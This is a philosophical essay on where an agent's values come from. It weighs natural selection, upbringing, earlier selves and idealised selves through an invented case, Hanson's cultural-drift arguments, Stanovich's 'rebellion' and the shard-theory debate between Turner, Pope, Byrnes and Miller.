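# Where an agent's values come from, and which source makes them its own: evolution, upbringing, earlier selves and idealised selves

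## What it means to ask where an agent's values come from

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and lets guide her. A passing desire is not enough, since a man who has given up smoking may badly want a cigarette and see no worth in having one. Values come from several sources. Natural selection shaped the temperaments people are born with, parents and neighbours taught them what to admire, and their own earlier choices committed them to some things and closed off others. People also sometimes reflect on what to value. These influences often conflict, and people then want to know which to follow.

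The question of where an agent's values come from combines at least four questions. The causal question is which processes, such as selection, teaching or reward, produced a value. Biologists, psychologists and historians can study this without judging whether the value is good. The question of ownership is what makes a value the person's own and not just something she finds in herself or that somebody put there. The question of authority is whether the value has any standing to settle what she has reason to do. The question of identity is whether a person whose value changes is still the same person. The economist Robin Hanson touches on several of these in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, published on Overcoming Bias, when he asks which of the influences that made a person she should embrace and which she should reject as error.

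An invented case helps keep the questions separate. Ruth inherited a cautious temperament, and her parents gave her a strict religious upbringing. At twenty she vowed to become a doctor and return to practise in her home town. She is now forty and has the medical degree, but she has not gone back, and she wants a life in music. She suspects that she would want something else again if she knew more about music as a living, the town, or herself.

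Writers on the subject have looked to at least five sources for guidance. An adviser who took one of them as final would tell Ruth:

- Selection: do whatever leaves the most descendants, and treat medicine and music alike as means to that.
- Upbringing: go home, and live by the faith and the duties your parents taught you.
- Present endorsement: take up music, if that is what you stand behind now when you think it over.
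- The earlier self: you gave your word at twenty, so keep it.
- The idealised self, the person Ruth would be with full information or longer reflection: do what she would want for you, even if that turns out to be neither medicine nor music.

These five accounts mostly answer different questions. Selection clearly helps explain why Ruth is cautious, but it is much harder to see why it should decide what she does at forty. Present endorsement is mainly a proposal about what makes a value her own, and the idealised self is usually a proposal about what has authority over her choices. The vow raises the question of identity, since it matters who made it. An account of how Ruth came by a value and an account of what she should do about it can therefore both be right, because accounts conflict only when they give different answers to the same question.

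Ownership and authority can also occur without each other. Ruth might hold a grudge against her brother and endorse it wholeheartedly, yet have no good reason to act on it. And the vow might bind her even if she no longer has any wish to keep it.

### Why a cause does not settle the rest

The psychologist William James, in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, separated the question of how something came about from the question of what importance or meaning it has now that it exists. A statement of fact answers the first and a judgement of value answers the second, and James held that neither can be deduced "immediately" from the other. On his view, even a good causal account of an agent's values would not by itself settle what they are worth. But "immediately" leaves open that the deduction might work with a further premise connecting origins to worth, and much of the dispute over the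 sources of values is about what that premise could be.

An argument that leaves the premise out commits what logicians call the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating where something came from as though it showed whether it is justified. "Genetic" here refers to origins, not genes. Erol, in *Genetic Fallacy and Its Application to an Anti-Immigrant Argument*, traces the term to the Greek and Latin words for origin. An argument from Ruth's churchgoing can therefore commit the fallacy as easily as one from her DNA.

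In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the philosopher Kevin Klement gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive is not evidence that the position is wrong, and if she had adopted it despite losing campaign funds, her courage would not be evidence that it was right. Whether a claim is true depends on its content, which is the same no matter who holds it or why.

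Klement is mainly interested in the exceptions, though. If the cat's being on the mat is part of what caused someone to believe that the cat is on the mat, the history of the belief guarantees its truth. If the belief came from a reliable process, one that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones, its history makes its truth likely. Looking at a nearby object in good light with good eyesight is such a process. It is harder to show that a belief is false from where it came from. Consulting a magic eight-ball is an unreliable process, but an eight-ball that answers yes-or-no questions is right about half the time, so the origin gives no reason to think any particular answer false. For that, the process would have to be what Klement calls anti-reliable, producing falsehoods much more often than truths, and he thinks such processes are rare. Discovering a bad origin can therefore reduce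 the support for a belief, but it seldom supports the opposite belief.

Discrediting the origin of a belief weakens it more when the belief has little other support. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, makes this his central point in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Someone who can prove that there is no largest prime number can ignore the fact that he first came to believe it while drunk. But if a friend claims that the CIA is tapping his phone and turns out to suffer from persecutory delusions, he has no proof to fall back on, and his listeners reasonably stop taking the claim seriously, even though the CIA could still be listening. Boudry thinks the label "fallacy" does harm, because in ordinary life the origin of a belief is often very informative about its credibility. He grants that an explanation of this kind never strictly rules the belief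 out, so he disagrees with the logicians less than his title suggests.

All of that concerns beliefs, and it is not obvious that values can be true or false. If there are facts about what is worth caring about, the processes that gave Ruth her values may have been good or bad at tracking those facts, and Klement's patterns of argument apply to values with little change. If there are no such facts, her upbringing cannot have been unreliable about them, and learning that she got her piety from her parents does not directly discredit it.

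Origins could still matter indirectly. Perhaps Ruth made her vow because her parents told her that the town had no doctor, when it had two. Learning this would weaken the case for the vow because the claim was false, and it would do so equally if a stranger had told her. Or perhaps her parents instilled a value by frightening her, and that makes her wonder whether the value is really hers. This worry is about ownership, and she could have it without thinking the value mistaken.

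The causes of a value do not alone decide whether it is the agent's own. Suppose Ruth and her brother inherited the same caution and grew up in the same house. He has spent years fighting his caution, while Ruth regards hers as good sense. The trait has nearly the same causes in both siblings, but they relate to it quite differently. Some philosophers hold that ownership depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together now, while others hold that it also depends on how she acquired them. The second view makes causal origin relevant, but it needs a principle for deciding which histories disqualify a value, and a list of causes cannot supply that principle.

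The gap between explaining a value and establishing its authority is easiest to see from the point of view of someone who has to act. Korsgaard (1992) gives an example in *The Sources of Normativity*, which Holloway Quarterly's *Normativity and Motivation* (2017) quotes. A person is hiding Jews in her house, and there are Nazis at the door. She feels morally obliged to risk death and say nothing. If she then learns that this feeling comes from an instinct designed to preserve the species, she may well ask why she should die to help preserve the species that produced the Nazis. The evolutionary theory might be a perfectly good explanation of her feeling, but in Korsgaard's words it "would not justify it from your own point of view".

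The example shows that an explanation can fail to supply a justification, but not that it destroys one the person already had. She might hear the whole evolutionary story and keep hiding the family, because otherwise the men at the door will murder them.

The same limit appears when values conflict. *Evolution to Autonomy* reports a lesson the writer Farber drew from the failures of evolutionary ethics: biology may explain where people's acquisitive and religious impulses come from, but that does not settle how they ought to reconcile the two. Likewise, a complete account of how Ruth came by her caution, her sense of duty and her love of music would not establish which should take priority when they conflict.

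### Remaining the same person

Ruth's old friends might say that she is not the person she was at twenty. They could mean that she has changed a great deal, or that the person she was then no longer exists.

People often use "identity" for the answer to the question "Who am I?". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, a person's identity in this sense consists of the properties she takes to define her, usually a small selection of those she has. The selection can change over time and could have been different. It can even include a property she lacks. For example, someone convinced that he is Napoleon may define himself by being an emperor. Identity in this sense is closely related to ownership, though feeling attached to a value may not be the same as the value really being one's own.

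Numerical identity means being one and the same individual at two times, however much that individual has changed. Moore and Gottlieb, in their lecture notes *Can you be selfish without a self?*, use the case of a teacher whose students see him today and again on Thursday. If he converts to Catholicism in between, he is no longer qualitatively identical with his earlier self, because the two are not exactly alike in every respect. He is still numerically identical with his earlier self, because the students have met the same man twice.

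When the friends say that Ruth has become a different person, they presumably mean that her character has changed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a remark like that presupposes numerical identity, because it assumes that she existed both before and after the change. So the friends are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the woman who wants to be a musician is the woman who made the vow.

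Philosophers disagree about what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at a later time. Most who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century think it is some psychological relation between the two. Others think it is being the same living organism, or having the same body, and that psychology plays no part.

Memory is the obvious psychological relation to start with, but identity is transitive and direct memory is not. If *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. Suppose a student pays a library fine. Years later, as a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her career in the law but nothing from her youth. If being the same person meant remembering the earlier experience, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the old woman would not be the student, which is impossible.

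The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, dealt with this by distinguishing two relations. He began with direct links between a person at one time and a person at another. Such links hold between a memory and the experience remembered, between an intention and the action that carries it out, and between two expressions of the same lasting trait. To avoid circularity, he used versions of memory and intention that do not presuppose that the same person is at both ends. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) also includes desires, tastes and ambitions in the list, which brings it close to what a person values.

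Psychological connectedness consists of these direct links. It comes in degrees, because the links can be many or few and strong or weak, and it is not transitive. Psychological continuity requires only overlapping chains of direct links. It is transitive, and Parfit treats it as having no degrees.

Ruth's life shows how connection and continuity can diverge. At forty she remembers a good deal of being twenty, and at seventy she will probably remember a good deal of being forty. By then she may have lost most of her memories of being twenty, along with every ambition she had at that age. If so, Ruth at seventy will be only weakly connected to the twenty-year-old who made the vow, but still fully continuous with her through her forty-year-old self.

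Parfit draws a comparison with kinship. In one sense of the word, the birds outside his window are his relatives just as his children are, because common descent links them all, however many generations back it goes. Nobody concludes that he must leave the birds an equal share of his money, since his children are much closer relatives.

On this picture, a change of values removes some of the links and leaves others. Ruth's ambition to practise at home has faded, but she still has her memories, her caution and presumably most of her beliefs. The change has weakened her connection with her earlier self without breaking the continuity between them.

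Whether the connection between a person's earlier and later selves loosens also depends on what counts as a link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a broader, causal definition, on which a later person is connected with an earlier one if she is in her present psychological states largely because of the states the earlier one was in. If Ruth's love of music grew out of the hymns she loved as a girl, this new value is by that definition a link to the girl, even though the girl never wanted to be a musician.

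People who speak of Ruth's "earlier self" usually just mean Ruth as she was twenty years ago. Parfit proposed a stronger use of the phrase, which he developed by imagining beings who divide and fuse. When a person's psychological connections to their past have weakened enough, through a marked change of character or a loss of memory, they could say "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self". He let the speaker decide where one self stops and the next begins, and he denied that there is an underlying person who is both selves. If Ruth spoke of herself this way, she could no longer assume that she made the promise she is thinking of breaking.

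## Natural selection of genes and memes as the source of values

Few people would follow advice to do whatever leaves the most descendants, but Hanson comes closer than most writers to defending it. He argues by elimination. His essay on Overcoming Bias starts from the observation that most people take on the values of their local culture and mix in their inherited temperament (whose influence twin studies try to measure), their experiences and perhaps some thought. The resulting values are detailed enough for the situations people usually meet and vague about almost everything else. Hanson thinks that someone who had to choose in a very strange situation would mostly react to its random surface features.

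That is a problem for anyone who wants to judge the distant future, and Hanson lists ten sources she could use to estimate her values. She can look at her past actions, and at her intuitions about possible choices, about outcomes and about the patterns she notices in both. She can also look at her associates' actions and intuitions. To get from these cases to new ones, she can interpolate, by finding a simple rule that agrees with all of them, or fit a curve, by accepting a simpler rule that gets some of them wrong. She can borrow principles from theorists, or copy how other people combine all this evidence into a best guess. Finally, she can ask what caused her to be as she is, since the answer may suggest a deeper and simpler rule.

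The argument relies on a comparison with curve fitting. Most people endorse some general patterns even where their own choices conflict with them. Ruth might believe in treating all patients alike but notice that she is curt with the poor ones. If she keeps the principle, she has to say that something led her astray when she was curt. Hanson calls this an error theory, and anyone who accepts one needs a way to tell which choices are errors.

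He considers two extremes. In the first, Ruth embraces every influence, however random. If her choices look inconsistent, she adopts whatever theory makes them consistent, however contrived. If the wording of a question tipped her decision, she becomes someone who values what she happened to pick. In the second, she sees herself as the product of the natural selection of genes and memes, and takes her core value to be winning that competition. Her other preferences are then guesses about how to win, and she will drop any that stop working.

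Most people stand somewhere between the two extremes, and Hanson says he can find no satisfactory principle for drawing the line. Following the local culture is safe in familiar cases, because the neighbours won't criticise, but they would disagree among themselves about strange ones. Joining a community of specialists and copying its most prestigious members is a good way to be accepted, but it's a poor way to find out what one values. Hanson also finds it hard to embrace every random influence, so he is tempted by the selection extreme and asks readers for other principled options.

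It is doubtful that the lack of a clear line justifies going to an extreme. People can't say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but they don't conclude that a single grain is one. The selection extreme also requires drawing lines. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson himself mentions open questions about whether all long-term descendants get the same weight and how to treat risks that would strike many of them together. Ruth would have to answer these questions before she knew what counted as winning.

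A reader who commented on the original essay rejected the demand for a principle. Someone can consistently say that her values are an accident of her biology, time and place, that they are still hers, and that she will apply them unmodified to the far future. The reader thought this choice couldn't be right or wrong unless there are moral facts independent of anyone's mind. The philosopher Sharon Street has used the influence of selection on values to argue against such facts. Hanson could accept the reader's point and still reply that she discards some of her intuitions as mistakes, so she needs some view of which ones. But she might discard those she cannot endorse on reflection, and it isn't obvious why that is less principled than counting descendants.

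### What winning would mean

Selection on genes can favour helping relatives, even when the helper has fewer children as a result. The biologist William Hamilton proposed that altruism evolves through kin selection because, as *The Animal Within Us* explains, a gene's success also depends on the survival of its bearer's relatives. Inclusive fitness takes those relatives into account. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of children the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra children the relative has as a result, and *r* is how closely the two are related.

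Suppose a gene variant inclines a woman to help her brother, and as a result she has one fewer child and he raises three more. For full siblings *r* is 0.5, so *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds the one child she gives up, and the variant spreads. Counting copies of the variant gives the same result. Her own child would have carried it with probability one half. Her brother has an even chance of carrying it and, if he does, passes it to each child half the time, so each of his children has a one-in-four chance. Her help therefore adds a quarter of a copy on average, because three quarters of a copy in his children replace half a copy in hers. If she had helped a first cousin instead, for whom *r* is one eighth, *rb* would be only 0.375 and selection would work against the variant.

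Relatedness in this sense means shared variation within a breeding population, not the total share of DNA that two creatures have in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that even chimpanzees share 95% of a person's genes. A sister is one-half related because any variant that sets a person apart from other humans has a 50% chance of appearing in her too.

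### Why evolved creatures do not pursue fitness

Hamilton's rule describes which variants spread, and people helped their brothers and sisters long before anyone had the concept of inclusive fitness. Yudkowsky mainly asks why evolution did not produce creatures that care only about inclusive fitness, which he thinks are possible in principle. Such creatures would not need a separate appetite, because they would eat knowing that food leads to offspring. They would lose interest in sweets as soon as sweets harmed their reproduction, and they would never bother with sex that involved birth control.

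His explanation is historical. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about remote consequences. They could not foresee that a youngster who eats fat now will live through the winter. Variants that made fat taste good spread because liking fat went along with survival, and the animal only had to learn where the fat was. When the ancestors of humans became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Selection works by small changes, but replacing all those rewards with a single concern for fitness would have required rebuilding the brain all at once. Even a full list of things worth wanting would be hard to fit into a genome. So people have many desires that once went together with reproduction, and these persist where the connection has broken, as when people enjoy sex just as much with contraception.

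It is often said that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness. This is a problem for the selection extreme, which treats each of Ruth's values as a guess about how to win. Her love of music is not a guess about anything. Selection may have favoured ancestors who had a capacity like this, but they did not enjoy music in order to leave descendants, and neither does she. If she spends a childless life on music, she has not failed at any aim of her own. To call that an error, Hanson has to assume that winning is her core aim, which the argument was supposed to show. He could reply that an error is only a departure from the simplest curve through her choices, but "leave as many descendants as possible" is a bad fit to the choices of anyone who uses contraception.

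### Memes, and a teacher without children

Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* for a unit of culture that spreads by copying from person to person. Many researchers now speak more broadly of cultural evolution. *Cultural Evolution for Economists* (Savitskiy, Mu and Henrich, 2026) applies the idea to socially transmitted beliefs, norms and practices. *Cultural Evolution* (Galor, Klemp and Wainstock, 2026) distinguishes vertical transmission, from one generation to the next, from horizontal diffusion. Human genes pass only from parent to child, but memes can also pass horizontally, so they can spread even if their carriers have no children.

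A man who teaches a religious way of life might have two children and time to train one successor if he marries, or no children and time to train four successors if he stays celibate. Selection on his genes would then favour marriage, while selection on the teaching would favour celibacy. Kin selection could in principle remove this conflict. By Hamilton's rule, a gene variant that inclined him to celibacy would also spread if his celibacy left his siblings enough land to raise more than four extra children in total. But his celibacy would help the teaching spread whether or not he had siblings.

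Memes may also help explain sacrifices that the usual genetic explanations do not, because a story about a martyr can win converts after the martyr is dead. The psychologist Theriault-Brown, in *Morality is a trick our brains use to save energy*, observes that kin selection does not explain soldiers who charge machine guns for people they are not related to. Nor does reciprocal altruism, which is help given in the expectation of a return, explain Joan of Arc's sacrifice, since she would not be alive to receive one. Theriault-Brown prefers a different explanation, that people hold to their deepest principles because giving them up would force their brains to rebuild their whole model of who they are.

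"Win at natural selection" is therefore ambiguous advice, since a celibate teacher can spread his memes without passing on his genes. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* denies that such a teacher is winning in the long run. If someone's actions make the colour purple more common, that does not mean she is winning, because purple spreads as part of a package that includes her genes and her other habits. If the rest of the package reproduces less than its rivals, purple will eventually decline with it. The Shakers seem to support this. They were a celibate Christian sect that could grow only by recruiting outsiders, and they have almost died out.

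Celibacy among priests and monks, however, has lasted for many centuries alongside lay families who have many children. Hanson can reply that the package includes those families. That defends the claim about packages, but it also means that the practice can last while the celibate's own genes become less common.

### Will descendants value descendants?

Hanson does not expect the present mixture of desires to last. Selection favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and valued having many descendants. In a stable environment, a set of habits can produce that behaviour. When the environment varies, habits work less well, and a creature that works out what would leave more descendants should do better. He predicts that with enough further selection, our descendants will "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants". He calls this one of the most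 disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

He applies it to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and he doubts that social rules would change it much. If a government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at winning its approval. He thinks the only way to avoid this is to make the relevant changes very slow, which would require a civilisation-wide government and, he fears, lead to slow decay.

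Yudkowsky agrees that a billion more years of selection might produce pure fitness maximisers, and thinks it would be foolish to let that happen. He adds that an agent that set out to maximise its fitness before then, without detailed knowledge of what leads to reproductive success, "would fall flat on its face".

Even if the prediction is right, Ruth cannot infer from it what she should value now, just as learning that her descendants would be cruel would not give her a reason to be cruel. Hanson answers that people who put little weight on reproduction must accept that tendencies like theirs will account for less and less of future behaviour. He says someone who builds a useful bridge and leaves fewer descendants as a result should ask whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer later. The question is fair for someone who cares about bridges, but it treats reproduction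 as a means of getting more of them.

In his 2026 post *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias*, Hanson says explicitly that adaptation need not be anyone's only value, but that no value lasts long outside a fairly adaptive package. He compares the situation to having an hour to pack a suitcase before an invasion, when what you pack matters but getting out in time matters more. This claim is much weaker than the selection extreme. On this view, selection limits what Ruth can preserve, but she still needs other values to decide what is worth preserving.

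### Cultural drift

Hanson's recent work is mostly about whether selection on memes still works. In his list *My Culture Posts*, he recommends starting with the April 2024 essay *Beware Cultural Drift*, and in October 2026 he condensed the thesis into *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*. He argues that cultural evolution needs variation between cultures, selection among them and surroundings that do not change too fast. A few centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Most faced frequent war, pandemic and famine, in an economy that took about a thousand years to double. People have since merged these into a few world cultures, so rich and peaceful that they almost never die, and the world economy now doubles about every twenty years.

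He thinks the damage is greatest for basic values. A hospital can try a new rota and see within months whether it works, but a town cannot test a new attitude to marriage this way, because neighbours punish those who deviate and the consequences may take generations to appear. He therefore advises continuing to experiment with means while being conservative about ends.

In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (September 2026), Hanson writes that the three conditions no longer seem to him enough to explain how fast cultures have decayed. He adds an explanation based on status, in which science, technology and business gained prestige by innovating, so elites in philosophy, politics and the arts began to prize innovation too, although they had no comparable data on which of their changes worked.

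His clearest evidence of decay is falling fertility. He says that births worldwide peaked in 2016 and that world population will start to fall in about thirty years, after which innovation will stop. Meanwhile the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) double in number every twenty years. He says that Christians took over the Roman Empire by growing at that rate for three centuries, an increase of about 33,000 times. He expects people to lose things that few earlier cultures had, such as democracy, gender equality and open inquiry, but he does not expect human extinction.

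The forecast is easy to doubt. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed Hanson, cites United Nations projections that population will peak around 2080 and is sceptical of extending such trends for another century or two. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on for the link between population and innovation, says his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, think that specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. The Amish might also change before their population has doubled fifteen times.

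Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, also worries about lost variety, but blames competition that is too intense rather than selection that is too weak, because intense competition rewards whatever scores best on easily measured proxies for people's real goals. Both diagnoses could be right, since Hanson means selection between whole cultures, and a society could have very little of that but a lot of competition for clicks or citations.

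A more basic objection concerns the point of view from which drift is bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk Hanson gave in 2024, points out that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that cannot sustain its numbers, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their culture that they would lose, and that he takes the outside view to show them the threat. The reply is reasonable, but it judges drift by the values people already have, whereas by the standard of his selection extreme, losing liberal norms would correct an error.

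Drift also does not show that a value is mistaken. Hanson lists the norm against slavery among those that have changed greatly in modern times. Perhaps nobody tested whether that change would help a culture survive, but this is no reason to think that slavery was acceptable.

### Stanovich's rebellion

The psychologist Keith Stanovich accepts much the same biology but takes the other side. In *The Robot's Rebellion* he treats human beings as hosts for two replicators, genes and memes, for which people are only a means of replication. The jacket text, quoted in *Stanovich, 'The Robot's Rebellion' (mini-review)*, describes a programme of cognitive reform. On this account, reflexive thinking dominates most of the time, and people need higher-order evaluation, in which they assess their own aims, to define goals as individuals.

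A couple who decide against children get what they want but don't pass on their genes. A man who leaves a sect that was taking his savings is better off, but the sect's teaching has one fewer carrier. On the selection extreme, the lost copies count against both decisions unless something else makes up for them. Stanovich sees the couple and the man as putting their own interests first.

Some readers of the review doubted that there was anyone for the rebellion to serve. They could understand promoting genes or memes, but not promoting their host, whose desires are a jumble produced by genes, memes, pathogens, chance and manipulation. The blog post *Where do human values come from?* (2011) takes a similar view. It adds that the genes and memes behind a person's values are often not her own, because other people and even parasites influence her for their own ends. Another reader asked how anyone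 could tell a real rebellion from a more sophisticated way of spreading genes and memes. People largely pick up rational reflection itself from one another.

One reply was that people also learn values from experience. Someone learning a new knot might get a tenth of the skill from her teacher and the rest by trial and error, and people find out what is worth caring about in a similar way. A sceptic answered that experience only teaches people new routes to built-in rewards, so a person wants ice cream because she wants fat and sugar. His opponent suggested replacing her ice cream with lard and sugar. If she objected, that would suggest she had come to value ice cream itself.

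Much of this dispute arises because subtracting genes and memes from a person can mean two things. It can mean removing everything they helped to cause, which would leave almost nothing of Ruth, since her caution, language and ability to reason would all go. It can also mean removing only what serves their replication at her expense. Most of what she cares about would then stay, including music, even though genes and hymns helped to cause her love of it. Stanovich needs only this second kind of subtraction, because a person's interests can differ from those of whatever produced her, just as children's interests can differ from their parents'.

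### The rodents

Another comment on Hanson's original essay describes a case in which the two views give different answers. In one future, a person's descendants have become small, mindless, mouse-like rodents. An alien race likes them, carries them around the galaxy on its ships and will keep them from extinction for millions of years. In the other, her descendants are intelligent people who also last for millions of years, but there are far fewer of them and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents are much more successful by the standard of natural selection. The commenter expects Hanson to prefer the people anyway, which would show that he wants descendants of a certain kind and not just as many as possible.

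Hanson could call that preference an error, since his essay warns that intuitions about very strange situations tend to follow random surface features. But whether one's descendants have minds is hardly a surface feature. He could also say that the rodents carry no human culture, so human memes fail to spread even though human genes do. But suppose the aliens' machines copied human songs and proverbs onto every ship, with nobody aboard who understood them. Genes and memes would then both be spreading, and it is hard to see why anyone should be pleased.

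Stanovich's view handles the case easily, because he never held that the number of copies is what matters to a person. It is less helpful with the commenter's next question, whether she wants her descendants only to be intelligent or also to be honest and kind. She would have to decide which of her own traits and values are worth passing on, and for that she still needs the principle that Hanson could not find.

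## Learning and upbringing as the source of values

Yudkowsky's explanation of why people do not pursue fitness leaves a large role for learning. A stronger view is that people build nearly all their values during their own lives, starting from a few inborn drives. On this view, Ruth's childhood in church would explain her love of music better than Stone Age conditions would.

The most explicit account of how learning might produce values is shard theory. The computer scientist Quintin Pope and the AI researcher Alex Turner published it in September 2022 as a contribution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023), describes it as focusing on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. Pope and Turner looked to people because they are the only general intelligences known to have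 acquired human values. Their theory is therefore a claim about human psychology, and evidence about people can count against it.

### From a friend's smile to a value

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. Most of its circuits start out nearly random and get their content from experience. It learns to predict its sensory input, and in doing so builds a model of the world. It also learns by reinforcement, so thoughts and actions that lead to reward become more likely to recur. "Reward" here means a signal that changes what the brain does later, which need not be a feeling of pleasure. Genes supply the learning machinery and some reward circuitry, which Pope and Turner describe as crude.

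*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was working, uses a friend's smile as an example. Suppose a girl decides to spend the afternoon with a friend and tells him a joke. His smile activates her reward circuitry, and her brain assigns credit to the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit him or to tell the joke. Those thoughts grow stronger and come to mind more readily in similar situations. After enough of these afternoons, she has a lasting inclination to seek his company whenever he is nearby. Pope and Turner call this kind of influence a shard, in this case a friendship-shard.

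The inclination depends on context, and she may not feel it during an exam. When several shards are active at once, Pope and Turner describe them as bidding. Her friendship-shard adds weight to plans she expects will bring her to her friend, while another adds weight to going home for dinner. Turner does not think of shards as small agents with beliefs, and he compares most of them to a thermostat. One reader noticed that this is very similar to a popular account of the lamprey's brain, in which different regions bid for mating, fleeing or tracking prey, and the striatum lets the strongest bid through.

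According to shard theory, the girl now cares about her friend rather than the reward, because the reward strengthened her thoughts about her friend. The same reasoning would answer the sceptic who thought that people want ice cream only for the fat and sugar. A defender of the theory points out that hardly anyone wants an electrode in their brain's reward centres, even though it might feel better than anything else in life. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, the theory's most thorough critic, replied that people cheat their reward systems all the time with drugs, video games and social media. Both observations seem right. A theory of learned values should explain why one person becomes addicted to fentanyl and another does not, and pointing to their different histories of reward does not yet explain much.

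A similar story could explain why Ruth sings. The hymns sounded good, the congregation smiled at her, and thoughts of singing grew stronger until she would sing even in an empty house. But the same process could give a smoker his craving for a cigarette after dinner. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose picture of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, complains that Pope and Turner say "values" where he would say "desires". His complaint is fair, because a craving is not yet a value.

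### Why genes might be unable to specify a fear of death

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that genes do not directly install even the most important human values, such as a fear of death or a love of family. To make people afraid of death directly, genes would have to specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death. But nobody is born with the concept of death. Children learn it, and it probably ends up in different neurons in different people. Genes are fixed at conception, so they cannot specify where the concept will be. Turner compares this to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees but cannot, before training, write code that finds where the system will store its concept of a tree.

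Turner thinks the same holds for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner and other people's status. Sensory signals are an exception. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so genes could specify a detector for cute faces and connect it to reward.

Turner argues that people's concern for others does not come from a circuit wired to a fixed position in the brain where the concept of a person forms. The concept might always develop in the same position relative to other concepts, since people learn to see edges, then shapes, then people. But the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the position found in sighted people would miss the concept in blind people, who would then lack any concern for others that depended on it. Since blind people do care about others, either the circuit does not exist or it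 is not what makes people care.

That rules out one kind of detector, but Turner admits that evolution might have found another. He put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%, then later lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute over whether chicks' pecking is innate. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had said it was, and his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The dispute is a good reason to keep investigating after someone calls a behaviour innate, but it supports Turner less than he suggests, because practically every chick still ends up pecking.

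A reader raised a stronger objection, that learned concepts become attached to old drives such as fear and hunger in the course of learning, without any circuit having to locate them. The circuits for these drives are much older than the cortex, where people store most of what they learn, and they affect the signals the cortex receives from the body. When someone thinks about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon, her body reacts, and her cortex has learned to predict the reaction. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this and that genes may have more access than he had supposed, but he knew of no evidence that they have meaningful access to abstract concepts.

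Turner's argument, if it works, rules out one way that genes could make people fear death, but it does not show that genes have no effect on that fear. Newborns can blink although they never needed to in the womb, so genes can evidently build a reflex in advance. Babies are not born with a fear of dying in the abstract, so if genes produce one, they presumably do it through a longer process that involves learning. Turner accepts that evolution selected for people who tend to favour their own group, but denies that it did so by wiring up a detector for thoughts about the group.

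### Miller's critique and the replies

Miller thinks shard theory comes close to the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. Pope and Turner allow some inborn rewards, but he points out that even the strictest behaviourists did, so this doesn't answer the criticism. He also thinks Turner's argument misunderstands evolution. A new genetic variant builds a slightly different animal and spreads if that animal does better, so genes never have to find anything in a finished brain. Nobody can fully explain how thousands of genes build a finger, but they do, so Miller thinks our failure to imagine how genes would produce a fear of death is no evidence that they don't.

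Miller's main evidence comes from behaviour genetics. Studies of twins and adopted children associate genetic differences with differences in political, religious and moral values, and often find that growing up in the same home matters surprisingly little. For many traits, the influence of genes increases as people grow up, whereas Miller argues that it should fade if genes only set up a few drives before birth and experience did the rest. Some inherited differences, such as those in sexual jealousy or in how people treat their children, cannot appear until puberty or parenthood. Brain imaging studies also associate genetic differences with differences in wiring throughout the cortex, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that genes specify only the older regions beneath it.

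Pope replied that he had never meant to deny any of this. He guessed that genes explain roughly half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He saw no reason why everyone should have the same reward circuitry, and he pointed out that breeders could hardly have tamed foxes by selection if reward circuitry did not vary between foxes. People also continue to receive rewards throughout life, so their behaviour could reflect those rewards more as they get older.

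Byrnes uses an imaginary girl called Alice to show how genes can influence a person's values more as they get older. Alice's inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her, but she never hears such ideas during her sheltered childhood, so she is not an authoritarian child. As an adult she reads more and meets more people, and when she comes across authoritarian arguments they appeal to her, even though her genes contain nothing about politics. Byrnes adds that some inborn rewards change with physical development, as when sex drive rises at puberty.

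This answers the objection about age, but Byrnes says he does not know what sort of inborn reward would make anyone sympathetic to authoritarianism. Without an answer, the replies show that genes could influence people's politics through reward, but leave open whether they actually do.

The imaging results are less of a problem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts with random connections and learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning. Only the fine detail of the connections is random. Byrnes thinks genes determine most of the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which makes people likely to learn particular kinds of pattern in particular places. Turner adds that genes can affect how learning works in a region. Mathematical ability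 is heritable, but he doubts that there was much selection for it among early humans. Genes that improve learning in the areas people later use for mathematics would explain why it runs in families.

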